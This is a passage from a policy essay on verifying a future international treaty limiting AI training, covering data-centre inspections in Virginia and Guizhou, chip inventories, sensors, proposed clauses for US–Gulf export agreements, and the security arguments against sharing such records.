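The operator might refuse to let inspectors in. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could make refusal a violation in itself and could presume that the refusing party was hiding something, as in nuclear non-proliferation. The technical staff would report the facts, and the Executive Council would decide what to do. But if the data centre were in the United States or China, the accused government would have a seat on that council. The treaty should therefore let the staff send their findings to every member without the council's approval.

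#### Virginia and Guizhou

The same recorder would have to work in Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else in the world, and in Guizhou, a Chinese province with many large ones. To stop either side from rigging the devices meant for the other, the treaty body could make them in one batch and then draw lots to decide which ones went to Virginia, Guizhou or Abu Dhabi.

In Virginia, the inspectors would have no export records to start from, so they would have to count the chips themselves. Congress would need to pass a law letting them into private buildings, as it did for chemical plants in 1998. Some halls would also run classified work. Harack and colleagues assume that intelligence agencies and militaries will use AI and that a treaty may have to cover even their secret uses. A simpler start would be to put such work in separate rooms, with electricity capped too low for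 a large training run.

Many of the chips in Guizhou would be Chinese, with keys issued by Huawei or another Chinese company. The US government would trust those keys no more than the Chinese government trusts Nvidia's. Power and network sensors avoid this problem because they work with any make of chip. Chinese law restricts sending important data abroad, so the detailed readings might have to stay in Guizhou, and treaty staff would read them there.

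BIS would also have to exempt verification work from General Prohibition 10 of the US export rules, which forbids anyone to service a chip they know was exported illegally. Some Nvidia chips in Guizhou may have arrived that way, and an American engineer who fitted a treaty sensor to one of them might be committing an offence.

Only part of this system could run today. Operators can already supply chip lists, electricity readings and signed logs, but the network sensors and tamper-proof enclosures still need development.

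### Clauses for a bilateral deal

Washington and a Gulf partner could prepare now for a handover by adding a few clauses to their next agreement. The published terms include none of the clauses described below.

1. **Transfer.** If both governments join a treaty limiting AI training, they will let its inspectors take over the visits and records under this agreement within 180 days. These duties continue even if the chips no longer need an export licence.
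2. **Record format.** Operators will record each chip's maker, model, serial number, building and arrival date in a published format, and keep customers' names in a separate encrypted file.
3. **Host-state copy.** The host government will receive a copy of all data sent to the United States, at the same time.
4. **Observers.** Observers from two third states, chosen by agreement, will attend at least one inspection a year and may publish whether the inspectors followed the procedure.
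5. **Reciprocal visits.** For each American visit, host-state officials may visit a data centre of similar size in the United States under the same rules.

The record format would be the easiest to introduce, because BIS could write it into licence conditions without negotiating with anyone. Section 1761 already directs the agency to keep reporting costs down and compile useful trade statistics, and a common format would help with both.

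The second sentence of the transfer clause matters most because, without it, an exemption like the one G42 received in July 2026 could end the duties before a treaty body took them over. The clause would not force either government to join a treaty, and a later American administration could still withdraw from the agreement.

With a copy of the data, the UAE could check what Washington told others about its data centres. But American companies rent chips there too, and they might object to Emirati officials holding a list of their projects. Encrypting the names would help if the UAE could not open the file alone. Reciprocal visits would probably meet the most resistance, since BIS does not license chips that stay in the United States and has no obvious power to make Microsoft admit Emirati officials in Virginia, though a company that wanted to sell more in the Gulf might volunteer one site.

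These clauses would be easier to add now than later. Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to become the template for other Gulf states and strategic partners. If it does, every agreement that copies it will lack these clauses too.

### The case against sharing

An American security official would have good reasons to reject most of these clauses. A complete file on the Gulf clusters would show where the chips are, how much power each hall needs and who has access to it. That would be close to a target list in a region where attacks have already damaged data centres. Foreign intelligence services would try to recruit the treaty body's staff and would need to succeed only once. Scher and colleagues strongly favour a treaty, but they admit that verification could leak sensitive information and that the agreement they propose would give up the American lead in AI.

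BIS's files would also expose its methods. A smuggler who could see which shipments BIS had checked, and which of those had passed, could work out what its officers tend to miss. Removing the names would not help much, because the pattern of checks would still be useful to a smuggler. Companies might also tell BIS less if they expected foreign officials to read their reports.

American officials would also lose leverage over whom G42 serves and whose equipment it buys if the UAE could satisfy a treaty body and ignore BIS. Washington can hold up the next shipment to Abu Dhabi without asking anyone, whereas a treaty body would have to consult its members.

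The argument about methods is convincing for old enforcement files, which BIS should probably keep, but much less so for a plain inventory in a format designed for sharing. As for leverage, the transfer clause would take effect only after the United States had joined a treaty. Washington would then give up its exclusive information about data centres in Abu Dhabi in return for information about those in Guizhou, which it cannot get by withholding chips. It could also keep its export licences. Baker and colleagues suggest that reliable checks on how buyers use chips could replace some bans on whole countries, which would let American companies sell more.

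### Building a new system instead

A treaty body could avoid these disputes by not reusing any rules, devices or records from the Gulf deals. Its rules would apply equally to every member from the start, and its devices would never have been in one side's custody. China would not have to wonder what BIS had left out of the records, and American companies would not have to worry about files they had submitted in confidence.

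Taking over the monitoring in the Gulf deals would probably save a treaty body less time than it seems. Harack and colleagues allow a few years for developing verification, and most of that time would go into hardware that the deals do not include. The takeover could bring forward the first stage, in which people count chips and watch buildings while engineers develop the rest of the system, but the finished system would hardly be ready any sooner.

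Setting up an inspectorate can take years. States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, and it came into force in April 1997. In between, a preparatory commission wrote procedures and trained inspectors, who began work within about two months of the convention coming into force. An AI treaty could use a similar delay, but Scher and colleagues warn that waiting makes verification harder because chips spread and more companies learn to make the scarce parts.

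A treaty body would not need many inspectors if they only counted chips. If two people can check 35,000 GB300s in a week, about 30 people working 40 weeks a year could check all of the world's roughly 20 million advanced chips once, excluding travel. The real number would be higher because older chips sit in smaller groups, but a treaty body could train that many people itself without taking over any existing inspectors.

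A treaty body might not have time to train inspectors. Baker and colleagues point to the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as shocks that led even rivals to cooperate quickly. If a disaster involving AI produced a treaty within weeks, its members would need inspectors, forms and procedures already tested in a working data centre.
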